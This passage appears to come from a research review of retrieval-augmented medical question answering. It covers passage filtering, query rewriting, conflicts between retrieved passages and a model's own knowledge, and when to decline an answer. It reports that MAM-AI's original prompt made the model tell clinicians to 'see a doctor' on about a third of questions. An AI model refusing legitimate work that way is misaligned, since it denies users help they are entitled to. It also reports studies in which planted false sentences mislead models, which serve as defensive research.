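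The drop in fully factual answers, from 68% to 62%, is a net loss of 12 answers out of 200. By McNemar's test, it would be significant only if the two rounds differed on 36 questions or fewer. Kim and colleagues also generated the answers with some randomness, because answers generated without it often broke the citation format. Some answers would therefore have changed by chance alone. The experts' agreement on factuality was a modest 0.51, where 1 is perfect. The loss may be real, but its size is uncertain. Llama's share of fully factual answers fell by only about a point in the first version, from 39.5%.

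A six-point drop in fully correct answers can come from a much smaller drop in the accuracy of single statements, because one false statement makes the whole answer count as false. If an answer contains ten statements, each with an independent 96% chance of being true, all ten will be true 66% of the time. At 95% per statement, that falls to 60%. In the first version, GPT-4o's factuality fell by 1.6 points when the experts counted single statements.

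Multiple-choice accuracy would barely have shown the problem. On the full question bank that supplied the exam half of the study, GPT-4o scored 71.1% without passages and 70.5% with them.

### Facts the models left out once they had passages

One might expect passages to make answers more complete, since they can only add information to the prompt. Yet completeness fell by up to 5.3 points. The first version shows where, by sorting the must-have statements according to what happened to the evidence for them:

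| Evidence for the statement | GPT-4o, without → with passages | Llama, without → with passages |
|---|---|---|
| In a passage that the model cited | 68.2% → 71.7% | 50.5% → 56.9% |
| In a passage that the model did not cite | 65.3% → 60.6% | 57.2% → 56.0% |
| In none of the passages | 64.2% → 62.1% | 51.3% → 44.8% |

The numbers are the shares of must-have statements that appeared in the answers. In the bottom row, Llama stated 51.3% of the facts from its own knowledge when it had no passages, but only 44.8% when it had 16 passages that didn't mention them. It still had the knowledge, and the prompt allowed it to use outside sources, but its answers left out some facts they had included before.

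This row is the study's best evidence of harm because which facts fall in it depends only on the search, and the models answered the same questions both times. The upper rows are harder to interpret because they depend on what the model cited. An answer that discusses a fact is more likely to cite the passage about it, so citing a passage and including its fact would be correlated even if neither caused the other.

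Kim and colleagues suggest that other passages may have distracted the models. A model may also use the passages as an outline for its answer. The passages contained 40.7% of the must-have statements, while GPT-4o gave about two thirds of them on its own and Llama about half. A model that wrote only what the passages supported would therefore have included fewer of these statements than one that ignored the passages.

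When GPT-4o cited a passage that contained a must-have statement, its answer still left the statement out 28% of the time, and better search can't fix those omissions.

If the same thing happens in research biology, the risk is greatest for well-studied genes. Suppose a biologist asks what p53 does and the search returns 16 abstracts about its mutations in one kind of tumour. The answer might leave out functions that the model would have listed without the abstracts, even if every citation is correct.

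### How a true passage led to a wrong answer

One patient asked, "What is the safest amount of Advil [ibuprofen] to take at one time?" With passages in the prompt, GPT-4o replied that 400 mg is the safest dose, which the experts considered an overstatement.

Several of the retrieved studies used 400 mg as the standard single dose for adults, for example to test whether two versions of the drug reach the blood in the same way. The studies may all have been accurate, but a dose that many studies use is not necessarily the safest, and a smaller dose of a painkiller is usually safer. A filter based on topic would probably have kept these passages, because they were about the right drug and about single doses.

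GPT-4o made a similar mistake with a blood test. Without passages, it classified a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL as normal. When given a passage that put the upper limit at 25 ng/mL, it classified the level as abnormal, although that limit did not apply to the case in the question.

Kim and colleagues inferred the cause of these errors by reading the passages and answers. A better test would have been to remove the passages about 400 mg and ask the model again, which they didn't do. Laboratory questions seem just as vulnerable to these errors. If most papers treat cells with 10 micromolar of an inhibitor, a model could report this as the best concentration even if the later papers had copied the first one's protocol.

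### Rewriting the query and filtering the passages

Kim and colleagues then tried to repair the search and the choice of evidence without retraining the retriever or the model that answers. The repaired system works in four steps:

1. The model answers the question step by step, without passages.
2. The retriever searches with this reasoning instead of the original question.
3. A second model reads each passage with the question and replies "Yes" or "No" to whether it contains supporting evidence. The system discards every passage that gets a "No".
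4. The model answers the original question with the remaining passages.

Rewriting the query helps with long case histories because the reasoning focuses on the details that matter for the diagnosis. It helps with short questions by adding medical terms that the patient didn't use. On MedQA, the filter, rather than the experts, judged 32% of the passages found with rewritten queries to be relevant, compared with 13% for the original questions.

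If the first line of reasoning is wrong, the retriever will search for passages about the wrong diagnosis and may well find some. The published results show only the average effect.

The filter is a copy of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the experts' ratings of 3,200 passages. Training was necessary because neither model was good at the task beforehand:

| Filter | Share of kept passages that were relevant | Share of relevant passages kept |
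|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 48% | 57% |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 70% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 59% | 66% |

The trained filter would keep about four passages from a typical set of 16, and roughly two of those four would be relevant. It removes most of the irrelevant text but also about a third of the relevant passages.

To test both repairs on new questions, Kim and colleagues used 2,374 questions from five medical exam sets. The table shows the average accuracy of nine models without passages, and how much it changed with ordinary and repaired retrieval:

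| Model | No passages | Ordinary retrieval | With both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | +2.1 | +6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0% | +0.7 | +2.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | −0.3 | +3.1 |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4% | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | −1.4 | +1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | −0.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | −2.6 | −1.0 |

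All nine models did better with repaired retrieval than with ordinary retrieval. Ordinary retrieval stopped helping once a model's baseline accuracy reached about 70%, except for a tiny gain for GPT-4o, while repaired retrieval helped every model with a baseline accuracy up to about 76%.

Rewriting raised accuracy more than filtering did. For Llama-3.1-8B, filtering alone added 1.8 points over ordinary retrieval and rewriting alone added 2.7. Together they added 4.5, the sum of the two gains, so they seem to fix separate faults. For Llama-3.1-70B, filtering alone added only 0.3 points and rewriting alone added 1.7. Replacing MedCPT with BM25 or a newer retriever did not consistently help across the five sets.

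The repairs also helped the small Llama with questions closer to clinical practice. It gained 5.0 points on 1,278 Clinical Challenges, case puzzles from the medical journal JAMA. On 2,019 past dermatology consultations, it ranked the right diagnosis first 10.5 points more often than without passages. Clinicians also compared its lists of diagnoses for 40 of those consultations without knowing which system had produced them. They rated the top three diagnoses somewhat higher with the repairs, but 40 cases are too few for a firm conclusion.

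### Why GPT-5.4 did better alone

GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy from ordinary retrieval than any other model tested. Its average on the exam sets fell by 2.6 points, and its score on the JAMA cases fell by 5.0 points, from 85.4% to 80.4%, or about 64 fewer correct answers. With both repairs, its exam average and JAMA score were each still 1.0 point lower than without passages. On the JAMA cases, that difference is about 13 answers and could be due to chance.

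Poor passages probably caused most of the loss, since better passages recovered most of it. Part of the recovery may also come from showing GPT-5.4 less text. The filter used an 8-billion-parameter model to select passages for a far stronger model, and a better filter might have recovered the last point.

Strong models can still need literature. GPT-5.4 could already answer most of these questions without retrieved passages, and the public exam sets may have been in its training text. It couldn't answer most of LitQA2's narrow questions about research papers on its own. Passages from the EMBL system raised its accuracy on LitQA2 by 61 points, although that system also searches differently.

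The expert ratings cover only GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, both from 2024, so they don't show where GPT-5.4 loses evidence. A newer model may be better at choosing relevant passages, and its remaining errors could come from a different stage.

### Is the search or the reader at fault?

Other studies that trace errors by stage differ on which stage causes the most errors. *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (2026) describes a system that searches images of document pages and can revise its query. One researcher sorted the system's errors on MedQA by main cause. In 35.9% of them, none of the 100 pages the system kept was relevant. In another 19.7%, the search found a relevant page among its first 2,000 results, but a filter discarded it. In 14.9%, a revised query was off topic, and in the remaining 29.5%, the model misread a relevant page.

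By that count, about 70% of the errors arose before the model read the right page. The filter alone caused a fifth of them, so the same kind of component that helped Kim and colleagues can also be a major source of loss. However, a single person assigned the causes and had to choose one for each error, even if several things had gone wrong.

Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, found nearly the opposite. MAM-AI runs offline on an Android phone and answers questions from nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Ren tested the retriever alone, then the model with passages known to be good, then the whole system. The retriever ranked third of seven, close to much larger cloud systems. But its passages didn't improve the answers of the small model on the phone, and they made larger models' answers worse. Neither a better retriever nor a re-ranker changed this.

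The difference probably comes largely from the collections. MAM-AI searches 87 hand-picked guideline documents on the subject its users ask about, while Kim and colleagues searched tens of millions of articles and passages on a wide range of subjects. A poor match is much less likely in a small, specialised collection. Ren also found that answers became vague when the guidelines lacked the right passage, so a good retriever doesn't make up for a gap in the collection.

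The most effective fix in MAM-AI was a new prompt. With the original prompt, the model replied "see a doctor" to about a third of the questions, even though its users are clinicians. The new prompt reduced this to about 3% and roughly doubled the amount of correct guidance, with almost no increase in unsafe answers. AI judges scored the answers, and nobody has yet tested the system in a clinic.

Very small models often fail to use the passages they are given. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) gave models the correct passage for general questions. In most of the 2,588 failures it examined, the output had no meaningful overlap with the passage. On questions that a 7-billion-parameter model couldn't answer on its own, it got only 14.6% right with the correct passage in the prompt, or about 21% if answers in the wrong format count. Larger models can fail in the same way.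 In the test by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B did not improve when given relevant abstracts.

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) varied the number of passages in the prompt from 4 to 200 on 50 general questions whose answers combine facts from different documents. It counted an answer as properly supported only if the search had found all the facts and the model had cited them all correctly. With more passages, the prompt was more likely to contain every fact, but the models were worse at identifying which passage they had used. Despite its title, the study therefore found that evidence was lost in both search and answering.

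A fact can also be lost when the search finds the right document but the text with the answer doesn't make it into the final prompt. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls this a packing failure. In biology, this could happen when a system retrieves a long paper and includes only its first few paragraphs.

### Testing causes directly

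Most of these studies classify errors after the model has answered. Changing the evidence and checking whether the answer changes is a stronger test. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) does this with 800 medical questions, replacing the retrieved evidence with evidence for other, randomly chosen questions. Scores fell by 5.18 points for a model rewarded in training only for correct final answers, and by 16.62 points for one also rewarded for using the evidence faithfully.

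The first model evidently got most of its right answers without the evidence it had retrieved, so readers could learn little from its citations about where the answers came from. A large drop isn't good in itself, though, because the second model's greater dependence on evidence also makes the quality of its answers depend more on how well the search works.

The drop in accuracy from swapped evidence also reflects both the loss of useful text and the addition of distracting text. To separate these effects, *MedAgent-R1* includes a third condition that replaces the evidence with a note that the search found nothing. The first model remained about as accurate in that condition too.

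Literature agents are harder to diagnose because an error in one search can affect the next. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) inserts a known fault at a chosen step of an agent's work on general questions. The fault might be empty search results, outdated evidence or one changed fact in an otherwise relevant document. A diagnostic program must then identify the faulty step. Because the researchers planted the fault, they know the right diagnosis and don't need experts to agree on it. An artificial fault may be easier to spot than a natural one, such as a mouse study used to answer a question about humans.

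### Doing it without 80,000 expert judgements

Few teams can hire 18 medical experts, so researchers are trying to automate the checks. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) splits an answer into single claims and uses small language models to judge whether the passages support each one, contradict it or do neither. It then looks up some claims in a database of biomedical relations. One example is the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. The passages don't mention Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous reaction to aspirin in such children, and the text check rates the claim as 93% likely to be supported. The database check lowers this to 18%.

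The checker agreed with GPT-4.1, the larger model that had supplied its training labels, on 87.4% of claims. This figure is high partly because most claims belonged to the "neither" group, which is easy to get right. For contradicted claims, which are the errors that matter most, its F1 was only 41.3 out of 100. When the database changed a verdict, the new verdict agreed with human judgement 69.8% of the time. Gaps in the database also worsened results for some models, because correct claims were marked as contradicted.

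In research biology, the closest equivalent to the stage-by-stage study is an older test of PaperQA2, reported in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024). The researchers wrote each LitQA2 question so that ideally only one paper contained the answer. They could then check automatically whether that paper appeared in the search results, ranked among the top 30 passages, passed a filter and was cited.

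PaperQA2's filter is more elaborate than the one for medical questions. A language model summarises every passage in relation to the question and scores its relevance, and only the best summaries go into the final prompt. Using GPT-4-Turbo as the filter raised accuracy significantly compared with no filter, while using GPT-3.5-Turbo or Llama 3 70B lowered it. A model that has not been trained to filter evidently has to be fairly capable to improve accuracy, which fits the poor results that Kim and colleagues got from Llama-3.1-8B before training.

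Tracking a single paper takes little work and needs no expert ratings, but it only works if that paper holds the whole answer. Answering a question such as "What does LENG8 do to RNA in the nucleus?" requires several papers, and an answer can cite the right ones and still leave out much of what they found. To measure these omissions, biologists would have to write their own must-have statements.

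## When a passage contradicts what the model already knows

A passage can be about exactly the right topic and still give the wrong answer. The model's own knowledge can be wrong too. When the two disagree and one of them is right, the model can make either of two mistakes:

context bias = P(model adopts the passage's answer | passage wrong, model's own answer right)

prior bias = P(model keeps its own answer | passage right, model's own answer wrong)

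The bar means "given that", and the model's own answer is the one it gives without a passage.

A test has to measure both context bias and prior bias. A model that ignored every passage would have a perfect context bias of zero, but its prior bias would be 100% because retrieval would never correct its errors. A model that copied every passage would have the reverse scores and would repeat any errors in the passages.

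### ClashEval: documents with planted errors

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured both biases on 1,294 questions about six subjects. Of these, 249 were about drug doses and came from UpToDate, a reference work for clinicians. The others covered news, Olympic records, dates, names and places. Each question had a document containing the answer, and the researchers made copies in which the answer was changed. They multiplied doses by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved dates by up to 100 years, and replaced names with similar or silly ones.

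One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which is 30 mg. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It adopted the document's figure when that was 30 or 45 mg, but stayed with 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

Over all subjects, the six models had these biases:

| Model | Context bias | Prior bias |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% |
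| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% |

These figures come from the paper's breakdown of which answer each model chose, and they fit the definition above. The figures in its summary of results are all half as large (a context bias of 30.4% for GPT-4o and 15.7% for Claude Opus), apparently because they are shares of all conflicts, including the half in which the document was right.

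All six models were much more likely to give up a right answer than to keep a wrong one. They followed the document less often when the planted value was far from the truth and, to a modest degree, when they had assigned their own answer a high probability. A rise of 10 percentage points in that probability lowered a model's preference for the document by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Even at 4.5 points per 10, a model that gave its own answer a probability of 100% would follow the document only about 22 points less often than one that gave it 50%.

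In a separate run, adding four related documents to the prompt lowered GPT-4o's context bias from 58% to 38%. But when the original document was correct, the extra documents lowered Claude Opus's accuracy from 94% to 84%.

Wu and colleagues also tried a simple correction in which they took the model's answers with and without the document and kept the one whose probability had the higher percentile rank. They compared ranks because answers given with a document nearly always have high raw probabilities. GPT-4o's accuracy on the conflicts rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. Its context bias fell from 61% to about 21%, but its prior bias rose from 4% to about 17%.

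### When two documents disagree

The errors in ClashEval are artificial. HealthContradict, the set of yes/no health questions from Zhang and colleagues, uses real web pages that argue for and against. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, repeated the test on six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The table sets their average beside GPT-4o's results from the original test:

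| Documents in the prompt | GPT-4o | Average of six open models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 82.4% |
| Correct | 97.5% | 91.6% |
| Wrong | 64.5% | 42.5% |
| Correct, then wrong | 94.5% | 82.5% |
| Wrong, then correct | 81.1% | 71.4% |

When given a wrong document, GPT-4o no longer correctly answered at least 17% of the questions it had answered correctly on its own. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, this share was at least 47%.

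Zhang and colleagues report a context bias of 58.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and 31.9% for Meditron3-8B. Their prior biases, the shares of wrong answers that a correct document didn't fix, are 66.5% and 38.3%. These are far higher than the 4% to 7% in ClashEval, probably because the documents are harder to use. A ClashEval document states the value outright, whereas the web pages Zhang and colleagues used average 2,347 words and may only imply a yes or no. A model that misinterprets a page will repeat its first answer, which counts as prior bias even if the model didn't favor its prior knowledge over the page.

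Some of the errors models make when given wrong documents come from following the prompt's instructions. In ClashEval, GPT-4 followed documents less often when the prompt invited it to use "reasonable judgment" than when the prompt told it to adhere strictly to the text. Its confidence in its own answer also had more influence under the "reasonable judgment" prompt. A figure for context bias therefore reflects both the model and its instructions.

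Reversing the order of the two documents changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of the open models' answers, and all six models did better when the correct document came first. Instructions can't explain this effect, because the rest of the prompt stayed the same.

The first position isn't always the stronger one. In the original test, four of the eight models did at least slightly better with the correct document second. Meditron3-8B, which was in both studies, lost 7 points in the newer one when the wrong document came first, but none in the older one. The two teams may have formatted the prompt differently.

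In a RAG system, the retriever's ranking usually determines the order of the passages, so a wrong abstract that closely matches the query can come first. One precaution would be to ask the question twice, reversing the order of the passages the second time, and to treat a changed answer as a warning.

### Newer models and a single false sentence

Like the older GPT-4o, models from 2026 also abandon right answers. In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) added one false sentence to each of 10,932 medical questions. The sentence supported a wrong option, for example by giving a made-up threshold for treatment. Across 11 configurations of seven models, an average of 51.5% of the answers that were right without the sentence were no longer right with it. In most of these cases (45.4% of the originally right answers), the model switched to the option that the sentence supported.

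With false sentences in the prompt, GPT-5.4 lost 36.1% of its right answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 39.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 65.0%. Gemini had been the most accurate of all the models on the medical questions without those sentences, but its higher accuracy didn't protect it.

These rates are somewhat too high. A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed a sample of the questions and judged that the original answer was still right in only 84.3% of them. In the rest, changing the answer may have been justified. The rates also don't measure how often an ordinary search returns a false passage.

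The stated source made a large difference. Models lost 69.5% of their right answers when the false sentence appeared to come from a guideline or another clinical document, 65.2% when it had no source, and 18.5% when it was presented as a patient's belief. A journal abstract is much closer to a clinical document than to a patient's belief.

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, used 8,627 of the same questions and also found that models discount claims from patients. GPT-5.4 chose the false option in 21% of cases after a sentence of fabricated evidence for it, and in 49% after a sentence with only the assertion that it was correct. Research papers don't comment on exam answer options, so the 21% is the better guide to the effect of a false passage.

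When the prompt contained a true sentence for the right option along with false ones for all the others, the average loss fell from 51.5% to 18.7%, and GPT-5.4's fell to 4.2%. Web search helped for a similar reason, reducing Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss on a set of especially hard questions from 81.5% to 16.1%. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still lost 40.7% with search, so the model has to be good enough to recognise which source is right.

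Longer reasoning had mixed effects. It lowered GPT-5.4's loss slightly, from 39.6% to 36.1%, but raised Flash-Lite's from 37.5% to 54.0%.

Warning three models that the added text might be false reduced their losses by 10 to 14 points. They still often accepted the false sentence even when explicitly allowed to reject it, so obedience only partly explains the losses.

### Do models mention the conflict?

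A reader could catch many of these errors if the answer mentioned that the passage disagreed with what the model knew. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, looked for such remarks in the answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models. They wrote documents that argued for plausible wrong answers to 86 questions on health, psychology and economics. Without a document, every model had answered each question correctly at least 80% of the time.

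The models usually adopted the document's answer, and only about a third of the responses mentioned a conflict. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often. Gemini and the open models often noted the conflict in their reasoning, which many chat interfaces hide, but left it out of their answers.

Luo and colleagues also gave the models tasks based on the same documents, such as drafting an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the false claim. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often, but when it did the task, it was less likely to point out the problem. All the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, so they were least likely to flag the errors a reader would also find hardest to spot. However, the models themselves rated plausibility, and an expert might rank the documents differently.

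These results agree with ClashEval that models resist absurd claims better than subtle ones. However, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, found that models hardly resisted absurd claims. They took 203 questions from Cochrane reviews, each with the reports of the clinical trials that answer it, and replaced the treatment throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an object such as a bowling ball, or a poison such as mustard gas. Nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly reported the trial results as if the treatment were real. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, the share of "uncertain" answers averaged less than 13 points higher than for the real treatments.

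The difference probably comes from the questions. In ClashEval, the model can compare the dose in the document with the one it would have given without the document. Mo and colleagues put the absurd treatment in the question as well and asked what "these studies" show, so a model that reports the result is answering correctly in a narrow sense. It should still have pointed out that bowling balls are not a medical treatment. In research biology, a strange claim can also be a real discovery, so a model that rejected whatever looks implausible would risk rejecting true findings.

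### The price of checking

If a passage repeats the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis and the model answers that it doesn't, the model may have noticed the error or simply ignored the passage. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, use the term context compliance for cases where the passage determines the answer although it conflicts with the model's knowledge. To bring the decision into the open, they had models work through five steps:

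1. Give the answer that the passage implies.
2. Give the answer from the model's own knowledge.
3. Compare the two.
4. If they differ, find the statement responsible and check it against established facts.
5. Decide on a final answer.

The test used 2,250 general questions, none of them specifically biomedical, each with an original passage and an altered one. Gemini 2.5 Flash got these results:

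| Method | Original passages | Altered passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 84.9% | 63.0% |
| Five steps | 67.2% | 78.1% |

The five steps raised accuracy by 15 points when the passage was altered and lowered it by nearly 18 when it was sound. On these figures, the procedure raises accuracy overall only if more than 54% of the passages are wrong, which should be rare in a search of biomedical papers. It makes more sense as a second stage, used when something already suggests a conflict. Chen and colleagues tried this too, using a prompt to rate how strongly the passage contradicted the model's answer. This was only about one point better than sending the same number of questions to the second stage at random.

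Adding one instruction to override the passage when it conflicts with established facts raised accuracy on altered passages to 73.5%, so allowing the model to contradict the passage accounted for about two thirds of the total gain.

The written steps didn't always determine the decision either. The researchers inserted into the reasoning a false statement that there was no conflict and the model would trust the passage completely. Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%. For three Claude models from the 4.5 and 4.6 generations, the same insertion changed accuracy by 7% at most, although the five steps had improved their answers by 2 to 5 points. A biologist can't assume that such a model's account of how it settled a conflict is accurate.

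### How much should a passage count?

A model can follow a fixed rule when a passage contradicts what it knows, either always following the passage or always trusting its own knowledge. *FutureBench (2026)* includes a prompt with the second rule, which tells the model that in such cases "the context is likely wrong; stick with your knowledge". A model that followed this instruction would resist planted errors, but it would also reject a new guideline that corrects an old one.

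Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that no fixed rule can work everywhere, because the right choice depends on how often the passages are right. Suppose a model holds odds of 4 to 1 that a dose is 20 mg and not 30 mg, and a passage says 30 mg. If these are the only two possibilities and the passage is right with probability *r*, then

odds of 30 mg after reading = odds before reading × *r* / (1 − *r*)

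Suppose the model gives 20 mg an 80% probability and 30 mg a 20% probability, and a passage reports 30 mg. If passages of this kind are right 90% of the time, the odds of 30 mg against 20 mg become 1/4 × 0.9/0.1 = 2.25, so 30 mg is 69% likely and the model should switch. If they are right 70% of the time, the odds are 1/4 × 0.7/0.3 = 0.58, so 30 mg is 37% likely and the model should stay with 20 mg. The two answers are equally likely when the passages' reliability equals the model's initial confidence of 80%.

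The calculation changes if a wrong passage could have given other doses. If only a fifth of wrong passages would give 30 mg, a passage that gives 30 mg is stronger evidence for it. At 70% reliability, the probability that 30 mg is correct would be 74% instead of 37%.

The ClashEval results illustrate the case against fixed rules. When GPT-4o's initial answer conflicted with the document and one of them was right, GPT-4o's final answer was correct 90% of the time if the document was right and 33% of the time if the initial answer was right. Its overall accuracy on these conflicts therefore rises linearly from 33% to 90% as the share in which the document is right rises from zero to 100%. Over the same range, the accuracy of ignoring every document would fall from 100% to zero. The two accuracies are equal when the document is right in about 43% of conflicts, so GPT-4o's behaviour is better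 above that share and ignoring documents is better below it. A system that knew the true share could choose the better option.

The size of a disagreement between the passage and the model doesn't show which one is wrong. A method called AdaCAD gives the passage more weight the more it changes the model's predictions. Pham and Tran tested AdaCAD by giving Llama-3.1-8B wrong context for questions that the model could answer alone. Llama gave a wrong answer 20% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 70% of the time with AdaCAD.

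Their own system has the model write short notes from memory six times, because a model tends to repeat facts it has learned and vary its guesses. A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true. The model then processes the notes together with the passage and writes out what each source states. A second trained program gives every candidate answer a probability, adjusts it for the reliability the user set, and gives no answer if no candidate is above 50%.

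Pham and Tran scored the system by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. On general questions they created themselves, it scored 45.3 with a mid-sized Qwen model, while the best competing method scored 29.4. They then recorded their predictions and ran it on ClashEval. With Llama, it beat two methods designed for conflicts between a document and the model's knowledge by 12 and 26 points, but it scored −29.1, meaning it gave more wrong answers than right ones. A method that ignored the document and declined 62% of the questions scored higher, at −9.5.

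Poor estimates explain part of that result. The researchers had set the reliability to 25%, but only 11% of the documents were unaltered. The system also gave an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time. The arithmetic is sound, but it needs two numbers that are hard to get. One is the reliability of the passages, which a biologist could estimate by checking a sample from the same collection. It will be lower if the collection still contains retracted papers. The other is the model's real confidence, which She and colleagues found to be a poor guide to accuracy on specialist medical questions, where a system would need it most.

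The method also depends on the model already knowing something about the subject. On questions about housing law, most of which the Qwen model got wrong on its own, the method scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for an ordinary prompt. It would probably also do worse than an ordinary prompt on questions about a little-studied gene like LENG8.

### When to decline

If a right answer is worth one point and a wrong answer costs *k* points, a system should answer only when

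P(best answer is right) > *k* / (1 + *k*)

With *k* = 1, the threshold is 50%, which Pham and Tran use. If a wrong dose is four times as bad as a right one is good, the threshold is 80%. In the example above, the system should then decline to answer even when the passage is 90% reliable, because 30 mg is only 69% likely to be correct.

A model's probabilities are useful here only if they tend to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, and a wrong passage can remove that difference. For the six open models that Han and colleagues tested, the AUROC for using confidence to tell correct answers from wrong ones was 0.81 with a correct document in the prompt and 0.48 with a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. With only a wrong document in the prompt, answering just the questions on which a model was most confident slightly lowered its accuracy.

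They therefore trained a detector to recognise confident but wrong answers, and ranked the answers by confidence minus the detector's estimate of risk. When the models answered only about a quarter of the questions, accuracy with wrong documents was 33 points higher than with ranking by confidence alone. A working system would probably gain far less, because the researchers trained a separate detector for each arrangement of documents, and a real system doesn't know that its only document is wrong. A detector trained on other arrangements did no better than confidence alone. Many of the items also share a question, so a detector may have learned which questions the models tend to get wrong.

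Ning, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MedTrust-RAG*, deal with a different reason to decline, which is that the passages don't contain enough evidence. Their system works like this:

1. It searches PubMed abstracts, textbooks, StatPearls and Wikipedia, merges the rankings and keeps 32 documents.
2. A language model called the verifier tries to write an argument for an answer in which every statement cites one of the documents.
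3. If it can't, it writes that the evidence is insufficient and describes what is missing. The system adds this description to the query and searches again, for up to three rounds.
4. A second model answers from the verified argument. If all the rounds fail, it answers from its own knowledge.

The verifier learned from over 17,000 examples of good and bad responses. The bad ones included faulty reasoning, wrong citations and refusals despite adequate evidence. On three sets of medical exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 64.1% with the full system, 61.0% with ordinary RAG and 59.9% when it reasoned without documents. Qwen3-8B averaged 72.6%, 69.9% and 69.4% in the same three conditions. Removing the repeated searches lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 3.4 points, depending on the model and question set, and removing the verifier's training lowered it by 1.2 to 4.3.

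The verifier was too cautious, often reporting insufficient evidence even though the documents contained enough. On MedMCQA, the rate of this error, as judged by an automatic checker, was 63.3% before training and still 49.1% afterwards. Each error leads to another search or the loss of a useful passage.

The verifier also checks only whether the documents support the argument, not whether they are true. A passage with a wrong dose would pass if the argument quoted it accurately. Catching that error requires comparing the passage with the model's own knowledge or with other passages. Comparing passages is difficult too. In *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts (2026)*, models received fixed sets of PubMed abstracts for 3,602 questions and consistently underestimated how serious the disagreements were. General reasoning and a readiness to decline to answer helped more than biomedical training did.

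MedTrust-RAG answers every question, even when it states that the evidence is insufficient. That suits a multiple-choice exam, where a wrong guess isn't penalised. It would also be reasonable for a well-known protein like haemoglobin, as long as the answer says that the search found no support. But for LENG8, no answer would serve a biologist better than a guess based on the gene's name.

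## How models weigh experimental findings placed in the prompt

Suppose a biologist asks whether encorafenib, a skin cancer drug, raises the activity of the gene LINC00342 in a line of stomach cancer cells. No paper in the collection reports that experiment, but a search finds two related experiments. The drug lowered the gene's activity by 28% in lung cancer cells and raised it by 45% in skin cancer cells. Both findings may be accurate, but they come from other cell types, so the model has to judge how far each one should shift the probability that the drug raises the gene's activity in the stomach cancer cells.

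In the stomach cells, the drug did raise the gene's activity. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) introduces the EDB-Bio test, which is built from cases like this one. Most of the researchers work at Edison Scientific, which developed PaperQA3.

### Hypotheses with known answers

EDB-Bio has 96,000 hypotheses for training models and 6,000 for testing them, divided equally among three fields. For each hypothesis, the researchers held back the result of one real experiment that tested it directly.

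| Field | Hypothesis | The experiment supports it if |
|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | Drug D raises (or lowers) the activity of gene G in cell line C | activity rises by more than 41% (or falls by more than 29%) and the change is statistically significant |
| Gene dependency | Cell line C needs gene G to grow | removing G harms growth at least half as much as removing a typical essential gene |
| Genetic association | DNA variant S raises (or lowers) trait T | a study finds the effect in the stated direction with p < 0.00000005 |

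The prompt contains up to 16 findings from other experiments. Some are closely related to the hypothesis, such as results for the same drug in other cells, and others are unrelated and serve as controls. Bioinformaticians with PhDs ranked the kinds of finding by relevance. In the main test, the prompt includes 2 to 16 findings, and the model outputs the probability that the held-back experiment supports the hypothesis. For a subset of 768 hypotheses, the test is repeated with every number of findings from 0 to 16. The forecast with no findings is the no-retrieval baseline, and the later changes in the forecast measure the effect of each finding.

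### Scoring a probability

Marking a probability as simply right or wrong would waste information, so Igoe and colleagues use the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (*p* − outcome)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and the outcome is 1 if the experiment supported the hypothesis and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% adds 0.04 if the outcome is 1 and 0.64 if it is 0. A forecast of 50% adds 0.25 either way, so a model that scores above 0.25 would have scored better by ignoring the evidence and always forecasting 50%.

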